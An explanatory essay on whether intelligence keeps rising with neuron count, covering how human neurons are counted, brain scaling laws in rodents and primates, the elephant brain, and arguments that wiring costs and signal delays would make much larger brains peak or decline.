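# Does intelligence keep growing with the number of neurons, or would much larger brains stop working well?

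## What is counted, and what "scaling up" a brain could mean

The largest mammal brains are about 100,000 times the size of the smallest, and large-brained groups, such as primates and whales, generally behave in more varied ways than small-brained ones, such as moles. Many biologists attribute much of that difference to the number of neurons, the cells that process and pass on signals in a brain. Nobody knows whether the trend would continue past humans. A brain of the human type with ten times the neurons would have roughly 860 billion. Its owner might follow thoughts that no one alive can follow, or might do only slightly better than a clever person does now. The brain might also work worse than an ordinary human one, or hardly work at all. Some of the disagreement arises because neuron counts are less certain than textbooks suggest, and because "scaling up" can mean several quite different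 operations.

### The parts of a brain

A neuron receives signals from other neurons and, when the combined signal is strong enough, sends a pulse along a fibre called an axon. An axon may be shorter than a millimetre or run from one end of the brain to the other. It ends in synapses, the junctions where one neuron influences the next. Grey matter, named for its colour, is made mostly of cell bodies and local connections, while white matter, also named for its colour, is made mostly of long-distance fibres.

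Nearly all of a human's neurons are in the cerebral cortex and the cerebellum. The cortex is the brain's folded outer sheet, on which perception, language and planning depend. The cerebellum is a densely packed structure at the back, best known for helping to coordinate movement. *The Human Brain in Numbers* (Herculano-Houzel, 2009) reports that the cortex makes up 82% of the brain's mass but has only 19% of its neurons. Most of the others are very small cells in the cerebellum. In principle, a brain could have several times as many neurons with no change to the cortex, but this has rarely happened in evolution. A chapter of *In the Light of Evolution* (2013), edited by Striedter, Avise and Ayala, reports about four cerebellar neurons for every cortical one in most of the mammals examined, regardless of brain size.

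### How many neurons a person has

The usual figures for the human brain are 86 billion neurons in total and 16 billion in the cortex. Both come from a 2009 study by Azevedo and colleagues of four brains, all from men aged 50 to 71. *Eighty-six billion and counting* (Goriely, 2024) reports that the mean was 86.1 billion and the standard deviation 8.1 billion, which with so small a sample gives a 95% confidence interval of 73 to 99 billion for the true average. Another laboratory later used the same technique on the brains of five women aged 71 to 84 and found a mean of 67 billion, with an interval of 61 to 73 billion. Goriely considers age, sex, brain weight and errors in the procedure as explanations, but finds that none conclusively explains the difference. Among the five women, heavier brains did not consistently have more neurons. The lightest, at just over a kilogram, had 72 billion,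 while one of nearly 1.4 kg had 62 billion.

Older counts from tissue slices were higher. Herculano-Houzel added the published figures for the cortex and the cerebellum and got a total of over 120 billion neurons.

*The uniqueness of the human brain* (Pittella, 2024) lists four counts for the cortex alone: Haug's, Pakkenberg and Gundersen's, the 2009 count by Azevedo and colleagues, and a recent one by Castro-Fonseca and colleagues.

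| Study | Method | Brains | Mean (billions) | Range (billions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haug | slices | 111 | 16.5 | 10–25 |
| Pakkenberg and Gundersen | slices | 94 | 21 | 14.7–32 |
| Azevedo and colleagues | dissolved tissue | 4 | 16.3 | not listed |
| Castro-Fonseca and colleagues | dissolved tissue | 43 | 10.2 | 7.2–14.4 |

The well-known figure of 16 billion comes from the smallest sample. A sample ten times larger, counted by the same method, gave a mean more than a third lower. Most of the literature still uses the figures of 86 billion and 16 billion. The error hardly matters for a thought experiment about a tenfold increase, but it matters a good deal when ranking humans against another species whose count is within a factor of two of the human count.

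Among the normal Danish adults whose cortical neurons Pakkenberg and Gundersen counted, the person with the most had more than twice as many as the person with the fewest. *Stereological estimation of total cell numbers* (Walløe, Pakkenberg and Fabricius, 2014) gives averages from the same work of about 19 billion for women and 23 billion for men, with considerable overlap.

### Two ways to count

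Nobody can count 86 billion cells one by one, so both methods count a few and multiply.

*The Isotropic Fractionator* (Herculano-Houzel, 2014) describes a counting method that destroys the tissue, which Herculano-Houzel invented with Roberto Lent. The researcher hardens the brain in a fixative, cuts out the regions of interest and grinds each piece in a detergent that dissolves the cells' outer membranes but leaves their nuclei whole. This produces a known volume of liquid containing loose nuclei. The researcher adds a dye that makes DNA glow, shakes the liquid to spread the nuclei evenly, and counts the nuclei in a few tiny samples under a microscope. If a ten-thousandth of a millilitre holds 100 nuclei on average, a millilitre holds a million, and 40 millilitres came from tissue with 40 million cells. An antibody that sticks to a protein in the nuclei of most neurons then shows what share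 of the cells were neurons. The method assumes that each cell has exactly one nucleus. It also misses neurons that lack the protein, including the large Purkinje cells of the cerebellum, though these are too few to change a total much.

Stereology counts cells in intact tissue. The researcher cuts the brain into slices, picks slices at regular intervals, and counts the cells inside small frames placed across each one. The frames cover a known fraction of the tissue, so dividing the count by that fraction gives an estimate of the total. Walløe and colleagues used this method on four human cerebra (the brain without the cerebellum and brainstem). They counted about 317 neurons per brain and estimated an average total of 19 billion, so each counted neuron represented about 60 million.

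Estimates made from slices can be wrong for several reasons. If cell density varies from place to place and only a few frames are counted, the estimate depends heavily on chance. Tissue also shrinks during preparation, which distorts any estimate based on volume. *The Isotropic Fractionator as a Tool for Quantitative Analysis* describes how older techniques could count a nucleus twice if it lay across two neighbouring slices, though modern stereology has rules to prevent this. Dissolving the tissue avoids these problems, but *Total Number Is Important*, a defence of stereology, objects that grinding destroys any record of how the cells were arranged, and that the count can be no better than the dissection before it. Laboratories also define "cortex" differently. Some count only the neocortex, the six-layered sheet that makes up most of it, while others include the hippocampus and the amygdala.

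The methods agree when done carefully. In *Three counting methods agree on cell and neuron number*, Miller, Balaram and colleagues (2014) dissolved the right primary visual cortex of one chimpanzee and sliced the left. Counting the dissolved nuclei by eye gave 652 million neurons, counting them by machine gave 665 million, and the slices gave 695 million. This was one region of one animal, with more than 300 sampling sites. Large brains have rarely been studied so thoroughly, and for the cortex of the minke whale the two methods differ fourfold. In humans, the choice of method cannot fully explain why counts differ, since Haug's slices and Azevedo's dissolved tissue gave almost the same mean, while the two studies that dissolved tissue differ by 6 billion.

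### From neurons to brain size

Biologists use a power law, y = a·x^b, to estimate sizes like that of the brain with 860 billion neurons. Here x is the number of neurons, y is the mass of the brain, and b is the scaling exponent. The constant a cancels when we compare two brains that follow the same law, so multiplying x by 10 multiplies y by 10^b. The brain becomes 10 times heavier if b = 1, and about 32 times heavier if b = 1.5, because each neuron then takes up more room on average. The exponent differs between groups of mammals. *In the Light of Evolution* puts it near 1 for primates and at 1.5 for rodents. *Cellular Composition of the Brain of a Northern Minke Whale* (Avelino-de-Souza, Patzke and colleagues, 2025) uses a slightly higher value for primates, 1.13, which would make the brain 13.5 times heavier.

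By that rule, a 1.5 kg human brain would grow to about 20 kg, or about 47 kg with the rodent exponent. The sperm whale's brain weighs almost 8 kg, so every statement about a brain this large is an extrapolation well beyond anything biologists have been able to examine.

A brain's size is a poor guide to how many neurons it has. *Of mice and men* reports about 25,700 neurons per cubic millimetre in human temporal cortex and about 137,600 in the same region in mice, more than five times as many.

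Before good neuron counts were available, researchers used the encephalization quotient to try to explain why humans outperform animals with bigger brains. It divides a species' brain mass by the mass expected for an animal of its body size, based on a power law fitted to many species. A quotient of 1 means the brain is average for the body size. According to Herculano-Houzel's 2009 review, humans score between 7 and 8 relative to mammals in general, the highest value of any mammal. Dolphins and other cetaceans score lower than humans, as researchers using the measure had hoped.

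Capuchin monkeys have much larger encephalization quotients than gorillas, but gorillas do better in comparisons of cognitive performance. The quotient also depends on which species are used to fit the curve that predicts brain size from body size. Against the primates in Herculano-Houzel's sample, the human brain is only 10% off the expected size. Nor does the quotient track the number of neurons. A 20 kg brain with 860 billion neurons would have a quotient of about 100 in an ordinary human body, but 7 or 8 in a large enough body.

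### Three ways to get a larger brain

As a species evolves a larger brain over many generations, selection also adjusts the size of its cells, the brain's wiring, the length of childhood and the body that has to feed the brain. The good health of a large-brained species is therefore weak evidence about what would happen if somebody added neurons and changed nothing else. Brain size is also limited by factors that have nothing to do with thinking. A larger head makes birth harder, and the adult human brain already uses 19 to 24% of the body's energy at rest despite being 2% of its weight, according to Pittella's review. If brains stopped growing at some point in human evolution, these limits may be the reason, so it does not follow that a larger brain would have thought less well.

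Individuals within a species also differ, and experimenters can widen the differences. *Endothermy, neuron counts, and other issues* mentions guppies bred for large or small brains, for example. Comparisons within a species are cleaner because the brain's design stays nearly constant, but they cover a narrow range. Human cortical neuron counts vary by a factor of two or three, far less than ten. An intervention that adds neurons may also change the animal in other ways.

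Scaling up can also mean engineering a brain, grown or built, that doesn't have to fit through a birth canal and gets as much food and oxygen as it needs. People usually have this in mind when they ask about ten times the neurons. Signals in such a brain would still take time to travel along axons, and its working neurons would still give off heat. Its limits depend largely on how much the engineer may change. A same-design enlargement changes only the size, keeping the same materials, cell types and rules of growth. Replacing axons with a faster kind of wire would make a different machine, and limits on the enlarged brain may not apply to it.

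### Three ways it could disappoint

People who doubt that bigger is better may be predicting any of three things. The mildest is levelling off, where each addition helps less than the one before. Suppose, for illustration, that ability rises by one step with each doubling of neurons. Going from 86 billion to 860 billion neurons would then raise ability by a little over three steps. Going from 860 billion to 8.6 trillion would raise it by the same amount but require ten times as many additional neurons. Ability would keep rising, but the gains from further additions would eventually be too small to matter.

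Decline is a stronger claim. It means that ability peaks at an optimum size and falls beyond it, perhaps because signals arrive too late, even though every cell is healthy. Malfunction means disorder, such as seizures or faulty development, and it could occur without a gradual decline first. Evidence for one of these is often poor evidence for another. For example, if the curve of ability against brain size flattens across all the brains available for study, it could be nearing a peak or have no peak at all.

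### What "intelligence" means in each case

Researchers mostly judge an animal's intelligence by the range and versatility of its behaviour. The capuchin monkey has a smaller brain than the capybara, a giant rodent (52 g against 75 g), but Herculano-Houzel finds the monkey's social and cognitive repertoire outstanding by comparison. She calls the similar advantage of monkeys over cows and horses "anecdotally evident". Laboratory tests are stricter, but it is easier to rank species with them than to measure how far apart the species are, and an animal can fail because the task does not suit its eyes or hands.

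Human intelligence is usually measured with a battery of tests, and the score shows where a person ranks among other people. An IQ of 130 means that someone did better than about 98% of the comparison group. It does not mean that this person is twice as intelligent as someone who scores 65, and because the scale is based on the people tested, it can't measure a mind far beyond all of them. Machines are usually measured by the share of a fixed set of problems they solve, or by the size of their errors when they predict text. The first measure stops being informative once a system solves nearly all the problems in the set.

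There is no conversion between these scales, so the claim that ten times the neurons would give ten times the intelligence has no clear meaning. Two clearer questions are whether the brain with 860 billion neurons would outperform the best people at things people already do, and whether it could do anything that no person can.

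## The view that more neurons make more intelligence

Suzana Herculano-Houzel, a neuroscientist who helped invent the dissolving method of counting neurons, is the best-known defender of the view that intelligence depends mainly on the number of neurons. She holds that a species with more neurons in the relevant parts of its brain is more capable, regardless of its brain weight or body size.

### Counting instead of weighing

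Monkeys behave more intelligently than some rodents whose brains are as heavy or heavier, and they also have more neurons. The capybara's brain is heavier than the capuchin monkey's, but Herculano-Houzel reports 3.7 billion neurons in the monkey's brain and only 1.6 billion in the capybara's. In the cortex, the monkey has 1.1 billion and the capybara 0.3 billion. The owl monkey and the agouti, another South American rodent, have brains of similar size, but the monkey has about four times as many cortical neurons (442 million against 113 million).

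These two pairs both compare a monkey with a rodent, so they are less independent than they look. Any other difference between monkeys and rodents, such as the monkeys' better eyesight or nimbler hands, would fit both pairs just as well.

For primates, Herculano-Houzel relies on a meta-analysis by Deaner and colleagues, who found that a species' absolute brain size predicted its cognitive performance better than its encephalization quotient did. Primate brain mass increases almost in proportion to the number of neurons, so she takes the result as evidence that the number of neurons matters. For the same reason, the result can't show that neurons matter more than mass, though it is good evidence against the quotient as a predictor.

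The biologists Gerhard Roth and Ursula Dicke reached a similar position but added signal speed. In 2005 they compared several candidate measures across species and concluded that the number of cortical neurons and conduction velocity, the speed at which a pulse travels along an axon, tracked intelligence best. In a later review, *Evolution of the brain and intelligence in primates* (2012), they wrote that differences in intelligence among primates correlate best with the numbers of cortical neurons and synapses together with the speed of information processing. That speed depends partly on the distance between neurons. If two cortices have the same number of neurons and equally fast axons, but the neurons in one are twice as far apart, each exchange of signals there takes about twice as long. Primates have both closely packed neurons and fast axons.

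### How rodent and primate brains gain neurons

Monkeys can have more neurons than rodents with heavier brains because brains scale differently in the two groups. In larger rodent brains, each milligram of tissue contains fewer neurons but about the same number of other cells. If the other cells take up as much room as they do in smaller brains, the average neuron must take up more. That room includes the neuron's axon, its synapses and the branches that receive signals, so much of the growth may be in the fibres. In primates, the number of neurons per milligram does not change systematically with brain size, which means the average neuron stays about the same size.

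The exponents in Herculano-Houzel's 2009 review can be used to calculate this. They differ a little from later estimates, but the contrast between the groups is the same.

| Structure | Exponent | Mass after doubling the neurons | Mass after a tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rodent brain | 1.550 | 2.9 times | 35 times |
| Primate brain | 1.056 | 2.1 times | 11 times |
| Rodent cortex | 1.744 | 3.3 times | 55 times |
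| Primate cortex | 1.077 | 2.1 times | 12 times |

When a rodent brain doubles its neurons, the mass per neuron rises by 46%. In a primate brain it rises by 4%.

Primate brains come closest to growing simply by adding neurons, but they stay this compact because the share of neurons with long-distance connections falls as they grow. According to *In the Light of Evolution*, if everything else stayed the same, including the share of neurons with long axons, the volume of the cortex should rise as the 4/3 power of its neuron number, or about 2.5 times for each doubling. Primate cortices grow less than that because the number of neurons connected through the white matter rises only as the 0.841 power. Doubling the neurons therefore adds 79% more of these long-range neurons instead of 100%, and their axons become about 18% longer on average. Herculano-Houzel, who wrote the chapter, doesn't think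 this does much harm, because in a network with dense local links, a few long ones are enough to keep the path between any two parts short.

She calculates that a rodent brain with 86 billion neurons, the human number, would weigh 35 kg. That is about four times as much as the largest whale brain, and she thinks it is probably more than any body could support. A rodent brain with the mass of a human brain, 1.5 kg, would have only 12 billion neurons, 2 billion of them in the cortex.

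A primate brain of that mass should have 93 billion neurons, including 25 billion in the cortex. By the usual counts, the whole human brain closely matches this prediction, but the cortex has about a third fewer neurons than predicted. If the more recent mean of 10.2 billion is right, the cortex has nearly 60% fewer. Herculano-Houzel calls the human cortex "slightly below expectations", which understates the shortfall, and the shortfall matters because the theory depends on cortical neurons. Still, even 10.2 billion is five times what the rodent rule would give.

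### The elephant

An African elephant's brain weighs about three times as much as a human's, which makes it an obvious test case. In 2009, before anyone had counted the neurons in an elephant's brain, Herculano-Houzel calculated how many a 4.2 kg brain would have under each rule. The rodent rule gave 23 billion, with 3 billion in the cortex, and the primate rule gave 241 billion, with 62 billion in the cortex. She guessed that the true numbers were closer to the rodent figures, because earlier samples of elephant cortex had contained few neurons per cubic millimetre.

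Herculano-Houzel, Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues (2014), in *The elephant brain in numbers*, then dissolved the brain of one adult male elephant. It had 257 billion neurons, three times the human number, so Herculano-Houzel's guess about the total was badly wrong. But 251 billion (97.5%) were in the cerebellum. The cortex weighed more than twice as much as a human cortex but had only 5.6 billion neurons, about a third of the usual human figure. A milligram of elephant cortical grey matter had about 3,700 neurons, compared with about 21,500 in humans.

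On the cortical version of the theory, humans are more intelligent than elephants because they have more neurons in the cortex. Whether that explanation holds depends on what the elephant's cerebellar neurons do. This elephant had 45 of them for every cortical neuron, about ten times the usual ratio. Herculano-Houzel and colleagues reason that if the extra neurons served the cortex, the cortex should have grown with them. They suggest that these neurons process signals from elsewhere, possibly to control the trunk or to communicate by infrasound, which is too low for people to hear. But they also acknowledge that the cerebellum contributes to cognition in other mammals, so the extra neurons could still matter for elephant thought.

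The count also changed the theory. The same laboratory had earlier proposed that ability follows the combined number of neurons in the cortex and cerebellum. The elephant has three times as many of these as a human, so that version is now very hard to defend. Restricting the claim to the cortex after seeing the result would look like an attempt to save the theory if Roth and Dicke had not already singled out cortical neurons in 2005. They estimated 11 billion cortical neurons for the elephant and 11.5 billion for humans, so the number alone could hardly have explained the difference in ability, and speed would have had to explain most of it.

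If the more recent human count is right, the human lead over this elephant falls from threefold to less than twofold, and the comparison rests on one elephant. Elephants' behaviour fits their cortical count reasonably well. They have good long-term memories, but *Genetic Mechanisms Underlying Cortical Evolution in Mammals* ranks them below chimpanzees at recognising themselves in mirrors and at using tools, though a test that suits an ape's hands may not suit a trunk. Defenders of neuron number also use neuron counts to explain why some animals with small brains are clever. *Bird brains* notes that songbirds and parrots have about twice as many neurons as primates with brains of similar size.

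### What the extra neurons might do

None of this explains why a brain with more neurons should think better. Scott Alexander's blog post *Why Should Intelligence Be Related To Neuron Count?* (Astral Codex Ten, 2025) illustrates the puzzle with a typical IQ question, which gives people about a minute to solve an unfamiliar pattern. It is easy to see how extra neurons could store extra facts, but much harder to see how they would help a brain with 150 billion neurons solve a pattern that a brain with 100 billion could not.

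Alexander considers several answers and is unhappy with most of them. One is that larger brains may have a larger region for matching patterns, but this doesn't explain why a larger region helps. Another is that they may store more patterns to compare with the new one, but a gifted beginner will still beat someone who has practised on thousands of these puzzles and so has stored far more patterns.

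Alexander's preferred answer is that concepts have to share neurons. Researchers who study artificial networks have found that a single unit often responds to several unrelated concepts, because the network represents more concepts than it has units. Each concept is a pattern of activity spread over many units, and the patterns overlap, so activating one partly activates others. In a simplified model where each concept is a random pattern over n neurons, the typical overlap between any two patterns is proportional to 1/√n. With ten times the neurons and the same concepts, interference between a given pair would fall to about a third. Alexander conjectures that a brain with less interference could search for solutions more accurately and keep a problem in mind for longer before it was lost in noise.

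A friend he quotes gives the more general explanation that a larger network can represent a richer set of functions, meaning rules that turn an input into an output. Similarly, someone drawing a curve with short straight lines gets a crude version with five lines and a close one with fifty. For a smooth curve, using ten times as many lines reduces the error about a hundredfold. This mathematics is well established, but its application to brains is not. The friend also compares neurons with words. A language of five words would be hopeless, but English and Chinese may both have enough words to say anything, in which case more words would add little. If brains are similar, a brain could also have enough neurons that adding more would help little.

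Spare capacity might still speed up learning. A learner finds a solution sooner when many combinations of units would solve the problem than when only one would. The friend speculates that brains may learn by holding many guesses at once and gradually favouring the better ones. A network that is too small can't keep the guesses separate, so getting better at one problem makes it worse at another.

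Scientific American's *The Limits of Intelligence* describes another possible benefit of a larger brain. A signal has more routes it could take, so its arrival by a particular route carries more information, and each neuron can fire less often. But this benefit grows slowly, because doubling the number of equally likely routes from 1,000 to 2,000 only raises the information each arrival carries from about 10 bits to about 11.

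Stephen Wolfram, in *What If We Had Bigger Brains?* (May 2025), imagines what having a larger brain would be like. Human languages have perhaps 30,000 common words, and he wonders whether a larger brain could handle millions of distinct concepts. People could then say in one word what now takes a phrase. Conversation would be quicker but more rigid, and learning the language would take longer. A larger brain might also have more working memory, the number of items a person can hold and manipulate at once, which is perhaps five to seven in adults. With more, people could follow more deeply nested sentences, and perhaps climb further up what Wolfram calls "towers of abstraction", in which each idea is built on the one below. They might also notice analogies between fields that no one today has time to learn together. Nearly all of this is conjecture, based mainly on artificial networks and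 Wolfram's own experience of designing a computer language.

Wolfram also thinks some limits would remain however many neurons a brain had. The only way to learn how some processes turn out is to go through every step, and a larger brain would be no better than ours at guessing the result. A brain also has to reduce millions of incoming signals to one course of action, since an animal can't walk in two directions at once. Wolfram thinks this is probably why people have a single thread of experience, and that a larger brain of the same design would have one too. It would still produce one stream of decisions, probably more slowly because it would have more to process. A person with 860 billion neurons would therefore not be like ten people thinking in parallel, which would take a different architecture. Wolfram does not fully agree with Herculano-Houzel, however. He thinks brain size matters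 relative to the size of the animal and the sensory input it receives, which is close to the idea she set out to overturn.

Working memory is the only explanation on this list with a fair amount of behavioural evidence. Cantlon and Piantadosi (2024), in *Uniquely human intelligence arose from expanded information capacity*, argue that humans differ from other primates mainly in how much information they can store and pass between mental systems in a given time. They cite an experiment in which some chimpanzees and capuchins learned one or two stages of a puzzle box by watching others, but only human children aged three and four copied the third. In another experiment, children with better working memories were more likely to organise a sequence of symbols into nested groups. Macaques needed extra training to do this.

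This suggests how a small difference in capacity could become a difference in kind. An animal that can keep track of two steps but not three will never learn a three-step routine, however long it practises, but a slightly larger capacity would make a whole class of skills available to it. Cantlon and Piantadosi link capacity to the number of cortical neurons and to their density. The link to density is weaker, since Herculano-Houzel found no systematic rise in density across primates. The experiments compare species and children that differ in many ways besides neuron number, so they support a role for capacity more directly than a role for neurons.

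### The argument from human ancestry

Over roughly 2.5 million years, the brains of human ancestors tripled in volume. Brain tissue uses a lot of energy, so natural selection would not have kept adding it unless the additions continued to help our ancestors survive and reproduce. Ancestors with larger brains generally made more elaborate tools, and modern humans can do mathematics. Nothing in this record suggests that the benefits had run out by the time brains reached their present size. The demands of birth and feeding could explain why the growth stopped.

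If the primate rule held throughout, tripling the mass multiplied the number of neurons by about 2.8, or one and a half doublings. A tenfold increase from the present size would take more than three further doublings, so even if the argument works, it covers less than half that many. It also shows only that the benefits of growth outweighed the drawbacks, which could be true even if each addition brought less benefit than the one before.

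The usual reply is that other things changed along with volume. According to the cultural intelligence hypothesis, which Cantlon and Piantadosi discuss as a rival to their own view, humans are exceptional because they learn from one another so well that knowledge accumulates over generations. Roth and Dicke also leave room for this. They find at least the rudiments of every aspect of human intelligence in other animals except language with syntax, and they call language a potent "intelligence amplifier". Farming, writing and science all appeared without another tripling of the brain, so large gains in what people can do don't require more neurons each time. The brain's internal arrangement changed too. Herculano-Houzel accepts that the relative sizes of cortical areas and the amount of white matter behind the forehead may have contributed to human cognition. Fossil skulls record volume much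 better than wiring, so they can't show how much each change contributed.

Cantlon and Piantadosi argue that culture needs a capable brain to work on, because a learner has to keep up with someone else's pace. Apes do not reach the level of a human child even when people give them far more social contact and teaching than they would otherwise get. The argument is persuasive, but it does not show that a still larger brain would get much more out of the same culture. The fossil record offers little support for that idea, since Neanderthals, as Wolfram mentions, had larger brains than ours.

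### Beyond the human size

Herculano-Houzel's data on primates stop at humans, who have the most neurons of any primate. For larger brains, the view consists of two extrapolations. The first, an anatomical one, is that the primate rule would still hold for a brain with ten times as many neurons as a human's. The cortex of that brain would have about 160 billion neurons if it kept its present share. The second is that such a brain would be more capable.

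Herculano-Houzel goes further and expects ability to rise exponentially with the number of neurons, because neurons act in combination. She thinks it might also jump when a brain passes some critical point. Tripling the neurons would then matter more in a brain that is already large, like a gorilla's, than in a squirrel monkey's. If she is right, the tenfold brain would be far more intelligent than ours.

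The argument that intelligence grows exponentially with the number of neurons is weak. The number of possible firing patterns does grow exponentially, since n neurons that are each either on or off have 2^n joint states. But a brain can use only a tiny fraction of those states, and nobody knows whether the number of useful ones grows nearly as fast. The number of synapses seems to grow much more slowly. According to *In the Light of Evolution*, limited evidence suggests that a given volume of brain contains about the same number of synapses in every species. If so, a primate brain with ten times the neurons would have only a little over ten times the synapses, because primate brain volume grows almost in proportion to the number of neurons. Intelligence could still rise steeply, but the number of possible firing patterns gives no reason to expect one curve over another.

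She also limits the claim to comparisons between species. Differences between individuals probably have other causes, so she sees no justification for concluding that a person with a larger brain is cleverer. This caution applies fairly strongly to an engineered human brain, because its extra neurons would come neither from a difference between species nor from ordinary variation between people.

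Roth and Dicke's version of this view gives less reason to expect intelligence to keep growing with the number of neurons. If intelligence depends on processing speed as well as neuron number, adding neurons to the same design has a drawback, because the brain gets bigger and many of its signals take longer to arrive. Humans score high on both number and speed among the species they studied, but a correlation among those species can't show whether the gain from more neurons would outweigh the loss of speed in a brain ten times the size.

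## The view that a larger brain would peak and then decline

Michel Hofman, a researcher at the Netherlands Institute for Neuroscience, thinks the loss of speed would eventually outweigh the gain from extra neurons, because the fibres between neurons multiply faster than the neurons do and get longer as the brain expands. In *Evolution of the human brain* (2014), he estimates that a primate brain's processing capacity would peak at about 3,500 cm³, two to three times the human volume, and expects larger brains to be less and less efficient. A 20 kg brain with 860 billion neurons would be far past that peak.

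### Why wiring grows faster than neurons

If each of U units sends a fibre to every other unit, the network has U(U − 1) fibres. Ten units need 90 fibres and a hundred units need 9,900, which is 110 times as many. No brain is close to fully connected. *A Connectomic Hypothesis for the Hominization of the Brain* uses round figures of 10 billion neurons with 10,000 synapses each, which gives two random neurons a one-in-a-million chance of a direct link.

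The growth is just as steep if each neuron contacts only a fixed share of the others, since a millionth of U(U − 1) still rises with the square of U. Suppose a brain gets ten times the neurons and each one still contacts a millionth of the rest. It would then have about a hundred times as many fibres, and each fibre would have to be longer because the brain is wider. For a rough calculation, assume that fibres of constant thickness fill nearly all of the brain. Their length grows with the cube root of the brain's volume, so the volume must increase by a factor v for which v = 100 × v^(1/3), which gives v = 1,000. A human brain enlarged this way would be ten times as wide and weigh about a tonne and a half. Real brains also contain a lot besides fibres, so the calculation exaggerates the effect of a small enlargement, but after a large one fibres would fill most of the brain.

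*Neuronal interconnection as a function of brain size* (Ringo, 1991) uses a model of this kind to argue that the share must fall as a brain grows. Hofman credits the anthropologist Terrence Deacon with the same conclusion. If the share stayed fixed, much of any increase in brain size would go into maintaining connections, and the longer axons would slow the brain down.

In real brains, the chance that two cortical neurons connect (p) does fall as the cortex grows. *Constancy and trade-offs in the neuroanatomical and metabolic design* derives the rate by dividing the synapses an average neuron has (M) by the cortex's total count of neurons (N), so that p = M/N. Synapse density hardly changes with brain size, so M depends on how much room each neuron has. Primate neurons spread out only slightly as the cortex grows, so M rises slightly while N rises almost as fast as the volume, and p falls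 as the −0.76 power of cortical volume. In rodents, whose neurons spread out more, the power is −0.26. The compact growth that gives primates so many neurons therefore also makes their networks sparser. A tenfold increase in volume would reduce p to 17% of its old value in a primate but only to 55% in a rodent.

*Scaling Principles of White Matter Connectivity* compares primate brains across a 350-fold range of sizes and finds that larger brains also have sparser connections between whole regions, especially over long distances.

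### Keeping signals on time

A signal's delay is the length of the axon divided by the signal's speed, so signals take longer to cross a wider brain unless its axons carry them faster. *Time is of the essence* (1994), by Ringo and colleagues, considers the corpus callosum, the bundle of axons that joins the two halves of the brain. In humans, most of these axons are less than a thousandth of a millimetre thick. A signal takes more than 25 milliseconds to travel along an average insulated axon between the temporal lobes, on the left and right sides of the brain.

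Evolution has made axons carry signals faster in two ways. One is myelin, a fatty insulation with gaps at regular intervals, which makes signals jump from gap to gap. Cochrane, Winter and Hardwick report in *Biological limits to information processing in the human brain* that myelin makes signals travel about ten times faster in an axon of the same width. Each axon can get this gain only once. The other way is to make the axon thicker, which takes up space.

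Wang, Shultz and colleagues (2008), in *Functional Trade-Offs in White Matter Axonal Scaling*, compared animals from shrews to whales and found that as brains get larger, white matter shifts from thin, slow axons without myelin to thick, fast ones with it. The fastest axons cross the cortex in 1 to 5 milliseconds and carry signals from the eye to the brain in less than one. But few axons are this fast, and most signals in a large brain travel on slower ones. Delays are longest and least precise in axons without myelin, which may convey information by how often they fire rather than by exactly when.

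Evolution could not speed up every fibre in the tenfold brain, because the thicker fibres would not fit. If that brain followed the primate rule and weighed 13.5 times as much as a human brain, it would be about 2.4 times as wide, and the 25-millisecond crossing would take about 60 milliseconds. In axons with myelin, speed rises roughly in proportion to width, so keeping the old delay would require axons 2.4 times as thick. Each would also be 2.4 times as long, so it would have 13.5 times the volume and take up the same share of the brain as before. But by the rule from Herculano-Houzel's chapter described earlier, the brain would also have about seven times as many neurons with long axons, so the long fibres would need about seven times their present share of the brain. White matter already fills about 35% of a human brain by Hofman's figures, which leaves too little room. The physicist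 Vijay Balasubramanian gives a less favourable figure for axons in Scientific American, 40% more speed for twice the width, which would make the shortage of space worse.

Brains seem to use thick axons mainly for long connections. *Short-range human cortico-cortical white matter fibers have thinner axons* reports that fibres linking neighbouring areas of the human cortex are thinner and have less myelin than fibres linking distant ones. Thickening the fibres in a long connection also makes the connection longer. According to Jan Karbowski, a computational neuroscientist, a corpus callosum that grew fast enough to keep both its connections and its speed would push the two halves of the brain so far apart that the benefit would disappear.

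How much an extra 35 milliseconds matters depends on the task. Catching a ball would be harder if it depended on several crossings. A line of thought that needed a hundred crossings in sequence would take 6 seconds instead of 2.5, a delay most mathematicians would accept for a good enough idea. In that case, delay alone would make the brain slower but no less able to solve the problem. Delay could still reduce ability if neurons had to combine signals that arrived close together, because the earlier signals would have faded by the time a late one arrived.

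### How large brains compensate

Brains manage with fewer direct links by dividing their neurons into modules, which have many internal connections and few to the outside. Mark Changizi, a theoretical neurobiologist, compares a mouse with a cow, whose brain has 100 times as many neurons. The cow's neurons could not add connections fast enough to stay as well connected as the mouse's, so its brain groups neurons with similar functions. Changizi thinks the larger number of specialised areas in big brains is mostly a way of coping with size, although biologists long regarded it as a sign of intelligence.

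Hofman's figures illustrate Herculano-Houzel's point that a few long links keep paths short. He estimates that each module in the human cortex connects directly to about a thousand others, and that a signal needs about two steps to get from any module to any other. With a thousand links per module, two steps can reach at most a million modules, and by the same arithmetic ten million modules would need about 2.3 steps. Real paths would be longer because many links lead to the same places, but adding modules still adds few steps. The greater problem is that each step has to cover more distance.

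These shortcuts seem to matter for thinking. Scientific American reports that Martijn van den Heuvel and colleagues found higher IQs in people whose brain areas communicated through fewer intermediate areas. Edward Bullmore and colleagues studied 29 healthy people and found the best working memory in those with the most direct and fastest communication. Both results are correlations, and the second study was very small, but they suggest that a brain that saved space by cutting its long links would lose mental ability.

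Another way to save space is for the two halves of the brain to do different work. Ringo and colleagues conjectured in 1994 that computations requiring fast, finely timed exchanges would come to be done within one hemisphere, because signals take too long to reach the other. Some anatomical evidence supports this. *Scaling Principles of White Matter Connectivity* found greater differences between the hemispheres in primates with larger brains. Among humans, *The hypothesis of neuronal interconnectivity as a function of brain size* found that larger brains favoured connections within a hemisphere over connections between the two.

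Behavioural asymmetries match brain size less closely. *Hemispheric asymmetries and brain size in mammals* notes that about 90% of people are right-handed, while studies of rats, mice, cats and dogs found no general preference for either side, and many individual animals had no clear preference. But common marmosets, whose brains are much smaller than those of cats or dogs, seldom lack a preference, so brain size can't be the only cause of these asymmetries.

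According to *Genetic Mechanisms Underlying the Evolution of Connectivity in the Human Cortex*, larger brains have fewer axons in a given area of the corpus callosum, but human neurons provide more synapses for incoming axons, so each axon probably reaches more cells. Counting axons alone may therefore exaggerate how isolated the hemispheres have become. The review also notes that "local" refers to different distances in different species. In a mouse, a neuron's local inputs come from less than a millimetre away, while studies of human brains use the word for distances of up to several centimetres.

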